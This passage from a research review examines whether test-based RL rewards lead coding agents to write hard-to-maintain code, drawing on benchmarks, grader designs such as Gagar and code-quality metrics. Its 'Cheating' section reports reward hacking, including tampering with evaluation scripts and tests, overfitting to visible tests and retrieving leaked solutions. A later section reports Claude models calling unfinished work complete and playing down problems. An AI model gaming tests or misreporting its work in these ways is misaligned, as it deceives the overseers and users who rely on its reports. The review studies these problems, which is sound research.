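The middle row accounts for most of the loss. Part of that is true by definition, since an agent that starts from code with a failing test can succeed only by repairing it. The agents could not see the hidden tests, so they had no direct sign that anything was wrong. But the inherited failures also made the new task harder. In one project, an agent had to add a function that parses a patch from a string. Its function split the string into lines, which dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own, it copied the line-splitting and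 failed for the same reason.

In 26% of the inherited failures, the tests required names, attributes or function signatures that the agent's code lacked, which again reflects a mismatch with the developers' choices. In 38% the code ran and gave wrong results, and in 28% the agent had produced no valid change. The penalty on the new task was still 4.4 points when Pan and colleagues counted only code that ran and gave wrong results.

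For training, it matters when each failure first became visible. At the second change, "fails earlier tests" means that the agent failed the first task. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents solved about 43% of the first tasks, and the standard reward already gives zero to the rest. Those failures cause problems at later changes because the experiment carries failed work forward, whereas a team that had those tests would have sent the change back.

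By the third change, the agent's second change may also have broken something its first got right. The tests for the second change alone may not detect this, but rerunning the tests from the first would. Pan and colleagues report both kinds of failure together, so their figures do not give the share that a rerun would newly catch.

### Agent code that passes its tests

Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that the earlier change had already solved, along with some that could not run, and still found the near-equality reported above for agent code that passes earlier tests. On the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. In CodeThread, however, agents lost about 5 points on rewritten functions, even though all of those functions had passed the regression tests.

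The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks. The 2.7-point figure covers both solving the new task and keeping the earlier tests passing. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. That interval includes a drop of 3 points but not one of 5.

The follow-up tasks also differ in how directly they depend on the agent's work. CodeThread has the agent rewrite the functions that the issue targets. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier changes, and the developers' changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file. If agent code hurts later work, tasks that barely touch it would dilute the average effect. SWE-Maintain's projects are also small. The largest losses in CodeThread came on multi-file changes to professional codebases, and SWE-Maintain includes few such changes.

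Pan and colleagues also had to compare pairs in which the agent had done well so far, and those tend to be easy tasks. Starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3% of these tasks, compared with 23.7% of tasks where the agent's code was failing. Comparing the pairs is fair because both runs attempt the same task, but it offers little evidence about agent code on hard tasks.

A model may also have seen the developers' code during its initial training on public repositories, which would make that version easier to work with and could inflate the gap in either study. Pan and colleagues point out that this advantage should also appear among the pairs with passing code, where they found none. CodeThread has no such check. It also uses older models, and newer ones may write code that is easier to extend.

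The evidence so far suggests that code that passes its tests makes the next task modestly harder when that task works directly on the code, and has little or no effect otherwise. Neither the standard measurements in CodeThread nor the six properties that Pan and colleagues tried predicted which code would cause trouble.

An end-of-task reward that reran the tests from earlier changes would penalize some of the defects that cause problems in later work. This would take little extra effort, since those tests already exist. The altered error handling in CodeThread would still pass and earn the full reward. Testing the function with malformed inputs might expose some of the altered handling, but someone would first have to decide how the function should respond to those inputs. Another option is to run a follow-up task during training and reward the original patch based on the result, which has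 its own drawbacks and risks.

### Longer sequences of changes

Two or three changes are a short history for a software project. Three other benchmarks let errors build up over longer sequences, but this makes it harder to tell whether later tasks are more difficult because of accumulated damage or would have been more difficult anyway.

*SWE-Milestone* runs the same 98 milestones in two settings. Each milestone is a coherent group of changes, and they come from seven projects in five programming languages. In the independent setting, every milestone starts from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous setting, the agent builds on its own earlier code, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. Scores are above 80% in the independent setting. In the continuous setting, the best of 15 combinations of model and agent framework,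 Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenHands, scored 38.03%.

These are not shares of milestones solved. The score for a milestone combines two quantities:

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here "required" is the number of failing tests that the milestone should make pass, "fixed" is the number of those that now pass, and "broken" is the number of previously passing tests that now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it stays low if either is low. A typical milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 regression tests. An agent that fixes all 17 and breaks 17 others has a recall of 1, a precision of 18/35, or 0.51, and a score of 0.68, so breaking fewer than 0.3% of the regression tests lowers its score by about a third.

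Under the stricter rule that every test must pass, the best continuous result was 13.37%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

Because the milestones are identical in both settings, their difficulty cannot explain the fall from over 80% to 38%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the independent setting and 21.1% in the continuous one. Failures also seem to accumulate over time. Recall kept rising almost linearly as the agents worked through the milestones, while precision levelled off. The agents could still build new features, but they kept breaking old ones, which stayed broken. An analysis of Opus 4.6 followed each broken test through later milestones. In the later stages, most recorded failures either were inherited from an earlier milestone or came from tests that could no longer run.

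One regression can lower the scores of many later milestones, so the 42-point gap does not directly measure how many new mistakes agents made. Some of the gap may also come from session length rather than the code, because the continuous setting keeps the agent in one long session where it has to compress and discard parts of its history. SWE-Maintain avoids this by using fresh sessions, and its gap is much smaller, but it also covers far fewer and smaller changes.

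A training reward that ran the full regression suite would detect many of these regressions as soon as they happened, but one that ran only a sample of tests, like Together AI's, could miss them.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents the test results. (CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of testing a project after every small change.) In each of the 100 tasks, agents start from an old version of a real project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, which a "programmer" agent then implements.

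Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half. Showing agents the failing tests therefore does not prevent regressions, although agents can repair them in a later round.

SWE-CI has a score that is meant to measure maintainability. For each round it takes the progress made towards the later version's test results, then averages over the rounds, with the option of giving later ones more weight:

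score = Σ_i γ^i a_i / Σ_i γ^i

Here a_i is the progress after round i, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. An agent whose early code is hard to build on should fall behind. But an agent that is better at programming will also score well in every round, however hard its code is to build on. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents resolve the easy requirements first and are left with the hard ones. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, and harder requirements could explain the increase just as well as worse code could.

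### Longer and more tangled code

The evidence so far concerns whether the next task succeeds, but tangled code might also slow down work that does succeed, or take more than two or three changes to cause a failure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the code itself as agents extended it. Each of its 36 problems starts from an empty directory and adds requirements at three to eight checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total. The specification covers only what the program must do when run, so the agent chooses the structure. For instance, an agent that writes a code-search tool for Python later has to add five more languages, which is much easier if it did not build Python into every function.

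None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 28.1% if tests from earlier checkpoints are left out. It therefore met all the new requirements at about 55 of the 196 checkpoints, but at 26 of those its code failed some earlier requirement, which is another sign that old failures carry forward. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a clean solution, so that the agent has to build on its own design choices. As a result, the benchmark cannot measure how much of the difficulty comes from those choices.

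They track two properties. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code or duplicate other lines. *Erosion* is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few large functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines (mass 200) and ten functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines (mass 20 each). Its erosion would be 0.5.

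Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories at up to 30 points in each one's history.

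| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' code, all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human repositories, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Small hobby projects and famous ones had similar averages, so the popularity of the human projects does not explain the difference. The comparison is still loose, partly because the patterns for wasteful code were built in part from code agents had been seen to write, which makes agents likely to score badly on them. The paper also reports that verbosity grows about seven times as fast in agent code as in human repositories, and erosion five times as fast. But the agent figures measure growth per checkpoint, which can add a whole feature to a small new program, while the human figures measure growth between two sampled versions of an established project, where a single feature barely changes the average if the codebase is large.

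An appendix tests whether erosion predicts failure at the next checkpoint and finds a correlation with passing of −0.018, which is practically zero. Total lines of code had a somewhat stronger correlation with passing, at −0.212, and a stronger one with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.502. Bigger programs cost more to extend no matter who writes them, so the correlation with cost is weak evidence about quality.

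The agents were also given instructions to write better code, and one set warned against habits such as unnecessary checks, heavy nesting and very large functions. With that set, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote tidier code. One of them passed slightly fewer checkpoints and the other passed the same number. Tidier code therefore brought no visible gain in later success over three to eight steps. The instructions may have distracted the agents from correctness, which would hide a benefit, and eight steps may be too few for one to appear.

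The results for effort in SWE-Maintain are similar. On the 325 tasks that agents solved from both starting points without breaking earlier tests, they used a median of only 3% more tokens when building on their own code. OpenHands was the exception, at 19% more.

In all of these experiments, the next developer is another agent. Patel and colleagues considered having people work on the agents' code but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers. An agent can read a 240-line function with 92 paths in seconds, while a person may need an hour to be sure which branch does what. The results are therefore weak evidence about human developers, such as the shop's next developer, who spends an afternoon on those two lines.

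## Whether the reward is what causes the debt

Agents sometimes write code that makes later changes harder, and the tests used to score them in training mostly cannot detect this. That does not show that the scoring causes agents to write such code, because they could have learned the habit elsewhere, for example from the public code they were first trained on.

A direct test would compare a model with a copy saved before reinforcement learning. Both versions would attempt the same tasks, and the comparison would use only tasks on which both produced a passing patch, because the trained version also solves harder tasks, whose patches may be harder to build on anyway. One separate agent would then carry out follow-up tasks on every patch. If it failed more often or worked longer on the trained version's patches, training would be the cause. Attributing the difference to the missing terminal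 value would require another copy, trained with a reward that included the difficulty of later work.

A search of published work found no experiment of this kind. Several studies did part of such an experiment, but they measured something other than how much work the code required later.

### Code before and after training on tests

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, come closest to testing whether the reward causes the debt. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen models to repair programs that each contained a one-line bug, using GRPO with the test result as the only reward. They then told the models to fix 1,205 new buggy programs and 1,512 correct ones. *Edit precision* is the share of changed lines that the repair needed.

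| Before → after training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs that pass after the repair | 36.5% → 55.1% | 41.2% → 63.9% | 72.9% → 76.3% |
| Edit precision | 35.8% → 30.0% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 49.8% → 43.2% |
| Lines changed per bug | 15.3 → 13.8 | 13.7 → 11.9 | 7.4 → 7.9 |
| Correct programs left alone | 30.6% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 26.9% |
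| Correct programs broken | 19.3% → 17.8% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

Precision fell even though a failed repair counts as zero and the trained models passed more often. Dividing precision by the share of bugs repaired gives a rough figure for successful repairs alone. That figure drops from about 74% to 50% for the smallest model and from 67% to 61% for the largest. The trained models also rewrote correct code more often, but they broke less of it, and the two smaller models changed fewer lines per bug than before training.

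Zhan and colleagues trained further copies with a reward that was two-thirds test result and one-third a score for making the necessary edits and few others. These copies passed about as often as the ones trained on tests alone, changed about three lines per bug and left 46% to 52% of the correct programs unchanged. Since the rest of the training was nearly the same, the reward affects how much the models edit. But nobody tried to build on the repaired programs. Unneeded changes give reviewers more to read, which is only a small part of latent debt. Alibaba had also already released the "before" models, so they may have been through similar training.

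Speed shows a related pattern. In *RLPF* (2026), Qwen3-32B solved 11.1% of a set of programming tasks before training, and 26% of its correct programs were slower than a baseline solution. Training on correctness alone raised the share of tasks solved to 50.0%, but 37% of the correct programs were slow. With speed in the reward, the model solved about as many tasks and only about 15% of its correct programs were slow. The share of slow programs may have risen under correctness training because fast programs are harder to write for the newly solved tasks, and the model still produced almost four times as many fast programs as before training. So correctness training did not obviously make the model write slower code, but it missed speed gains that a different reward achieved.

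One comparison suggests that training with checkable requirements can teach a model care as well as erode it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined a model's logs on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model worked out what had to change and what had to keep working before it edited anything. It also needed fewer steps, with the median on one set of 113 tasks falling from 150 to 98. However, the close reading of the logs concentrated on tasks the model had newly learned to solve, where one would expect to find careful work.

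### Cheating, where the evidence is stronger

*The Verification Horizon* tests whether the reward causes cheating by changing the reward and observing the behaviour. The Qwen Team first reviewed training attempts by Qwen-Turbo, which passed 59.99% of the time overall, and recorded seven suspicious behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Points from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
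| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Mining the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

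The overall rate includes the suspicious attempts, so the real gaps are a little wider. Attempts that overfitted to the visible tests had a pass rate about 12 points lower than attempts that did not.

These rates may not predict what training will reinforce, because the table pools all tasks while GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Taken at face value, they imply that training will spread solution retrieval and discourage overfitting. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that on hard tasks overfitted attempts pass 40% of the time and other attempts 30%, and that on easy tasks the rates are 90% and 80%. If 80% of the overfitted attempts but only 35% of the others are on hard tasks, the pooled pass rates are 50% for overfitted attempts and 62.5% for the others. Overfitting then looks 12.5 points worse in the pooled data, but training would reinforce it because it does 10 points better on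 every task. Retrieval's advantage could also be misleading if solutions are easiest to find online for easy, well-known issues.

In the Qwen Team's experiment, adding a monitor to training cut passes won by a trick from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read fresh attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. Clean passes rose from 40.22% without the monitor to 60.53% with it, while the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Late in the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes dropped sharply.

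This is good causal evidence that a reward based only on tests made that model cheat more. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a trick it did not recognise would count as clean. The result also covers only cheating, not ordinary shortcuts like the shop's.

Whether training increases cheating also depends on the tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed built to study cheating, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was fine-tuned on examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. Its cheating rate on a separate set of short problems rose from 4% to 41%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on ordinary repository tasks that had not been made easy to cheat on, then tested them on requests that contradict their tests, so that only a cheat can pass. On repository problems, both models cheated less than before training. On shorter problems, one model's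 cheating rate stayed at 0.5% and the other's rose to 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13%, respectively, after training on tasks that invited cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero on the same tasks. When Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the loopholes unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two Claude models. This is consistent with shortcuts becoming more attractive as careful work fails more often.

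### What people who use the models report

Ordinary sloppiness is harder to count than cheating, and much of the argument that training encourages it comes from users' experience. In *faul_sname's Shortform* (2023), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, the user faul_sname argues that models have become worse at writing clean code as they have become better at writing code that works.

The example is a function that finds the distance from each point in a network to the nearest of several starting points. The version in the style of the original GPT-4 is short and clear but does not work. The version in the style of Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost certainly works, but it repeatedly checks the same inputs and includes a branch for a situation that cannot arise. The suggested cause is that newer models have to write code that runs the first time, because a bug loses them the reward and a redundant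 check reduces it little or not at all. Bronson Schoen adds, in a reply, that models in training "never have to maintain code they wrote". Training tasks are also much easier to build around passing tests than around writing code that people find easy to extend.

This mechanism is plausible, since a usually useless check that occasionally lets an attempt pass slightly raises the pass rate, which the reward selects for. But the two functions are thin evidence for it, because they are imitations of each model's style, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ in many ways, including their training data.

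Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, gives a fuller account, based mostly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models left large tasks unfinished, described them as complete and played down problems. In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that maintained backward compatibility.

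A reward based on those tests would have scored this as a success. The researcher mainly blames "poor RL incentives" in how companies grade work that is hard to check, and suggests that training rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious, but acknowledges that this is a guess. The researcher also expects much less trouble on typical programming tasks with a person closely involved. But maintainability is hard to check even on those tasks, so the explanation could still apply to latent debt.

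### Other explanations

The debt could also come from imitating mediocre code, since models learn to program from public code and a lot of it is poor. If agents were only copying it, their code should look like it, but the agents' code in SlopCodeBench was clearly more verbose and eroded than code in human repositories, even if the measure was somewhat biased against agents. Imitation probably does set the starting point, because the smallest model in *PreciseCoder* was already changing 15 lines to fix a one-line bug before the test-only training. Garrett Baker, who also replied to faul_sname, points out that future models will learn from public code that today's models wrote, so a style that came from the reward could survive a change in the reward.

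Vague instructions may also contribute to the debt. The Qwen Team point out that a maintainer's wishes may depend on offline discussions and project conventions that are missing from the written task, so the agent cannot follow them. The team had a model label engineers' reactions in 125,528 sessions with a coding assistant, and it attributed 21.1% of the negative reactions to misunderstanding and 56.6% to errors in execution. These reactions came during the conversation, so they leave out anything that went wrong weeks later. Instructions do affect style, since explicit warnings more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion in SlopCodeBench. But this also means the model could write tidier code and by default did not, and training helps set that default.

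An agent may write a second copy of a function it never read if the project doesn't fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early near the end of its 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, had less of this problem but still tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The researcher suspects a link to training, because if running out of context meant failing the episode, a model would learn to wrap up early. In that case, limited context causes defects partly through the reward.

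The before-and-after test would separate the reward's effect from these other explanations, because both versions of the model would have the same early training, requests and window. Without that test, the most defensible reading is that models start with some of these habits and that a test-only reward does little to remove them. The *PreciseCoder* results suggest that such a reward can make at least one of them worse.

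### Whether competition would correct the reward

Choi (2026), in *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, argues that the market will deal with the problem. Choi writes for Greptile, a company whose product reviews code changes. Choi reasons that good code is simple and easy to modify, so an agent working on it reads less, writes fewer lines and uses fewer tokens, which costs less. Choi predicts that developers will favour the models that let them ship reliable features fastest, and that companies whose models write tangled code will lose customers. Choi concedes that AI companies currently earn money per token and that the industry is still concentrating on getting the technology to work at all.

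The saving looks small so far. Agents in SWE-Maintain needed barely more tokens to build on their own code than on the developers'. Choi expects the cost of complex code to grow exponentially with the size of the codebase, which would make the saving large in big codebases, but offers no measurements.

Even a large saving would be slow to affect training. A customer would have to notice that changes were getting more expensive, attribute this to the model that wrote the code rather than to the project's growth, and switch to another model. By then, the company that trained the model may have replaced it, or a competitor's model may be doing the maintenance. Losing customers also reflects the model's overall performance, whereas the reward has to distinguish between two patches for the same task. If both pass, they still get the same advantage. Competition changes this only when a company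 turns maintainability into a score.

faul_sname expects this to happen without any new technique, because models can already give useful code reviews, and predicts that companies will do it once good code becomes a bigger competitive advantage than high benchmark scores. At least one company has started, with the grader that Dong and colleagues built at Xiaomi, though their account does not show that customers' complaints prompted it. Redwood Research expects companies to fix the problems that are easy to notice and measure fairly quickly, and is sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the harder ones. A customer can see an unfinished task the same day, while a function that is hard to change may go unnoticed until someone needs to change it.

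## Judging code quality when the task ends

One remedy keeps the reward at the end of the task but adds a grader. After the tests have run, the grader reads the finished patch and estimates the problems it will cause later, so two passing patches can receive different rewards. The grader is in effect estimating the terminal value V(s_T), which the standard reward sets to zero. Trainers can still discard the container when the episode ends, and they don't have to wait weeks for problems to appear. But this remedy covers only problems that are visible in the patch or that a good reader could foresee from it.

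### What reviewers find in passing patches

Maintainers already make this kind of judgement whenever they decide whether to merge a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how far their decisions differ from test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from people.

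Reviewers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for strict and inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were about 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. More thorough tests could catch many patches in the first two groups, but they reveal little about verbosity or ignored conventions. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in quality.

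The models had one try and no feedback, so METR does not claim to have found a limit on their ability, and newer models may do better. A maintainer's rejection is only a rough guide to the problems a patch would cause later. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, so a grader that imitated them perfectly would be just as inconsistent.

### How Gagar grades a group of attempts

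Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi built a grader into reinforcement learning with a method called Gagar. The method works on groups of attempts in which some passed the tests and some failed. The grader is a language-model agent with access to the task, the repository, and the patch, test output and full log of every attempt. It starts from a summary, opens the parts that need a closer look, compares the patches with the surrounding code and can run its own checks. If it confirms that an attempt used a leaked solution, that attempt's reward drops to zero.

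The grader reads the whole group of attempts together because needless complexity is much easier to recognise beside a simpler patch that passes the same tests than in a single patch. Failed attempts give it context, such as which requirements were easy to miss, but it ranks only the passing ones. For every negative judgement, it must cite a place in the patch, an event in the log or the result of a run.

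Each passing attempt gets a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and a weighted average of the scores gives an initial ranking.

| Criterion | Weight | Signs of a poor patch |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the approach | 0.30 | Works around a symptom |
| Precision | 0.25 | Scattered special cases, redundant fallback logic |
| Minimality | 0.20 | Unrelated refactoring, redundant helper functions |
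| Side effects | 0.15 | Changes to unrelated behaviour, new risks in core code |
| Consistency with the codebase | 0.10 | Ad hoc mechanisms, mismatched style |

The attempts also fall into three tiers based on their scores. The top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion, no severe fault in how the agent worked and no unresolved regression. An attempt falls to the bottom tier if it contains an unrequested rewrite or a workaround aimed at the tests, scores 1 on approach, or scores 2 or less on both minimality and side effects. All other attempts go in the middle tier. The grader can reorder attempts within a tier if it explains why, or leave them tied.

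Tier and rank determine a discount factor f. In the top tier, the best attempt gets 1 and the rest get 0.9. In the middle tier, the factors fall in equal steps from 0.85 to 0.4, and a lone attempt gets 0.85. Every attempt in the bottom tier gets 0.2.

Multiplying the advantages of passing attempts by these factors would shrink the group's positive total while leaving the negative total as it was. Gagar therefore scales all the passing attempts back up by a common number λ:

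A*_i = λ f_i A_i, with λ = Σ_j A_j / Σ_j f_j A_j

Both sums run over the passing attempts only. Failed attempts keep their original advantages.

Suppose four of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. If the grader puts two of the passes in the top tier and the other two in the middle, the factors are 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4.

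| Passing attempt | Factor | Advantage from tests alone | After the discount | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.635 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.571 |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.540 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.254 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 1.575 | 2.0 |

Here λ is 2.0/1.575, or about 1.27. The best patch now gets two and a half times as much reinforcement as the worst, and the total is unchanged.

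In practice, Dong and colleagues cap λ at 1.5 and then subtract the group's mean again. Without the cap, a lone passing attempt would recover its full advantage, however poor its quality, because there are no other passing attempts to share it. With the cap, a lone bottom-tier pass in a group of eight gets about 0.34 instead of 0.875.

The tier greatly affects the advantages of the shop's two patches, which both started at +0.75. The shortcut, which swallows every exception, is very short and would probably score well on minimality. If the grader scores its approach at 2, it alone falls in the middle tier and gets a factor of 0.85. After redistribution, the careful patch has an advantage of about 0.81 and the shortcut has 0.69, a gap that would hardly deter shortcuts. If the grader scores the approach at 1, the shortcut falls to the bottom tier, and the advantages become 1.14 for the careful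 patch and 0.24 for the shortcut.

### Whether redistribution can reverse selection

Under Gagar, a patch that passes its tests always keeps a positive advantage, which limits how strongly the method can discourage shortcuts that pass more often than careful work.

In the earlier group of 16, where all four shortcuts passed and half of the careful attempts failed, the advantages summed to +1.5 for the shortcuts and −1.5 for the careful work. Suppose the grader recognises every shortcut and puts it in the bottom tier, while all the careful passes tie for first place. Each careful pass then gets an advantage of 0.55 and each shortcut 0.11, and the sums shrink to +0.44 for the shortcuts and −0.44 for the careful work. Training still moves towards shortcuts, though much more slowly. Lowering each shortcut's reward from 1 to 0.2 and computing the advantages as usual would have moved training away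 from shortcuts.

More generally, suppose shortcuts are still rare and the grader gives every careful pass a factor of 1. Shortcuts then lose ground only if

f × p_s × (1 − p_c) < (1 − p_s) × p_c

The left side is the credit that an average shortcut attempt earns by passing, and the right side is the penalty it receives by failing. With pass rates of 60% for shortcuts and 50% for careful work, f must be below 0.67, which Gagar's lower factors satisfy. If shortcuts pass 90% of the time, f must be below 0.11, but Gagar's lowest factor is 0.2. A charge subtracted from the reward can be milder in both cases, since the break-even charges worked out earlier were 0.17 and 0.44.

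In return, Gagar's mistakes do less harm than a direct penalty's, because a good patch that gets a bad grade still earns some reinforcement. Gagar also meets the condition that Masud and colleagues set for extra signals, since no grade can make up for failed tests.

### What the grading changed

Dong and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters, with and without Gagar. They tested both versions on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that shares its name with Together AI's agent. The score of the version trained on tests alone fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, when they stopped training it. The version trained with Gagar scored 62.2%.

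Much of that 12-point gap comes from the collapse in the comparison run's score. Measured against that run's score at step 20, Gagar's advantage is under 4 points, or about 5 at Gagar's peak of 63.4% at step 44. The Gagar version also took fewer turns, averaging 112 per attempt at step 28, compared with 132 for the other version. Both results concern success at the current task, and they suggest that grading code quality need not make the code less correct.

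Claude Opus 5 judged the quality of patches from 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which version had produced each one. On a weighted scale of five criteria, the Gagar version averaged 4.03 and the other version 3.70. Among passing patches, the Gagar version won 69.8% of comparisons on average.

Opus 5 applied the same five criteria as the training grader, so its scores show that training moved the model towards what the grader rewards and that a second model detected the change. Whether the patches take less work to maintain is still unknown, because nobody did later work on them.

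Another run tested the rescaling by applying the discounts without restoring the lost credit, and training became unstable. Attempts grew from 47,000 tokens to 114,000 over 30 steps, compared with 70,000 under the full method. The pass rate on DeepSWE fell from 56.5% to 48.8% between steps 18 and 20, then partly recovered. Because penalties for failure outweighed rewards for success, the model was mainly learning what to avoid. Dong and colleagues add that this result is not evidence against lowering rewards directly, since subtracting the group's mean afterwards restores the balance. They did not test that approach, which could reverse selection more easily.

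Grading is also slow. The first version used Claude Opus 5 as the grader and took about 2,000 seconds per group. Xiaomi's own model, trained for grading, takes about 600 seconds, and the system grades finished groups while it generates attempts at other tasks. Ten minutes per group is practical for a company training at this scale, but it adds a lot of computation to running the tests.

### Rewards built from code metrics

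A cheaper grader counts known faults. In 2025, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined standard code-checking programs with some checks of their own to detect problems of maintainability, security, performance and reliability. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark through 2.5 for a medium problem to 10 for a critical one. If the weights add up to W, the quality score is

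quality = 1 / (1 + W)

The analysis takes less than a second and includes a check for empty or overly broad exception handlers. That check would have flagged the shop's import without a language model's judgement.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models, with one to three billion parameters, on 200 invented Python problems. The total reward was 0.2 for correct formatting, plus 0.3 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 times a quality score. Quality scores rose for all three models. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.77 to 0.88, and its share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69%. For the smallest model, OLMo, the share of tests passed fell from 31% to 22%. Human judges who did not know which model had written which program preferred the quality-trained Qwen model's output in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. The programs were short, and the judges read them but did not try to change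 them.

The weights can give a failing program a higher score than a correct one. A correct program with one medium problem earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.29, or about 0.64, while a program that fails every test without triggering any check earns 0.7. The score also counts findings without adjusting for how much the program does, so a program that does less has fewer chances to lose points. It is least sensitive in codebases that already have many problems, where new ones are likely to cause the most trouble later. In a codebase with ten medium problems, an eleventh lowers the score only from 0.038 to 0.035.

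Companies have started to use metrics of this kind in training. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes penalties for complexity, duplicated logic, dead code and departures from a project's conventions, which the company applied after checking that a patch was correct. Cosine reports that its coding model, Lumen Outpost, scored 5.6 points higher on the Slop-Bench benchmark than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. The comparison does not separate the effect of the penalties from the rest of that round of training.

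Metrics have worked poorly as targets. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of model-written code. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique targeted. Optimising a single automated signal sometimes produced fixes that satisfied the checking program but not human reviewers, or led models trained by reinforcement learning to write trivial code.

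Kadam then compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. The baseline was to generate several solutions and keep the one ranked highest, with the ranking based largely on a checking program. Repeatedly feeding the checking program's findings back to the model beat this baseline only on the program's own counts. A language-model judge rated the resulting code lower than the baseline's for every model.

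Even a genuine improvement in the metrics may not make later work easier, because the standard complexity measures had almost no estimated effect on later success in CodeThread.

### Tests of structure

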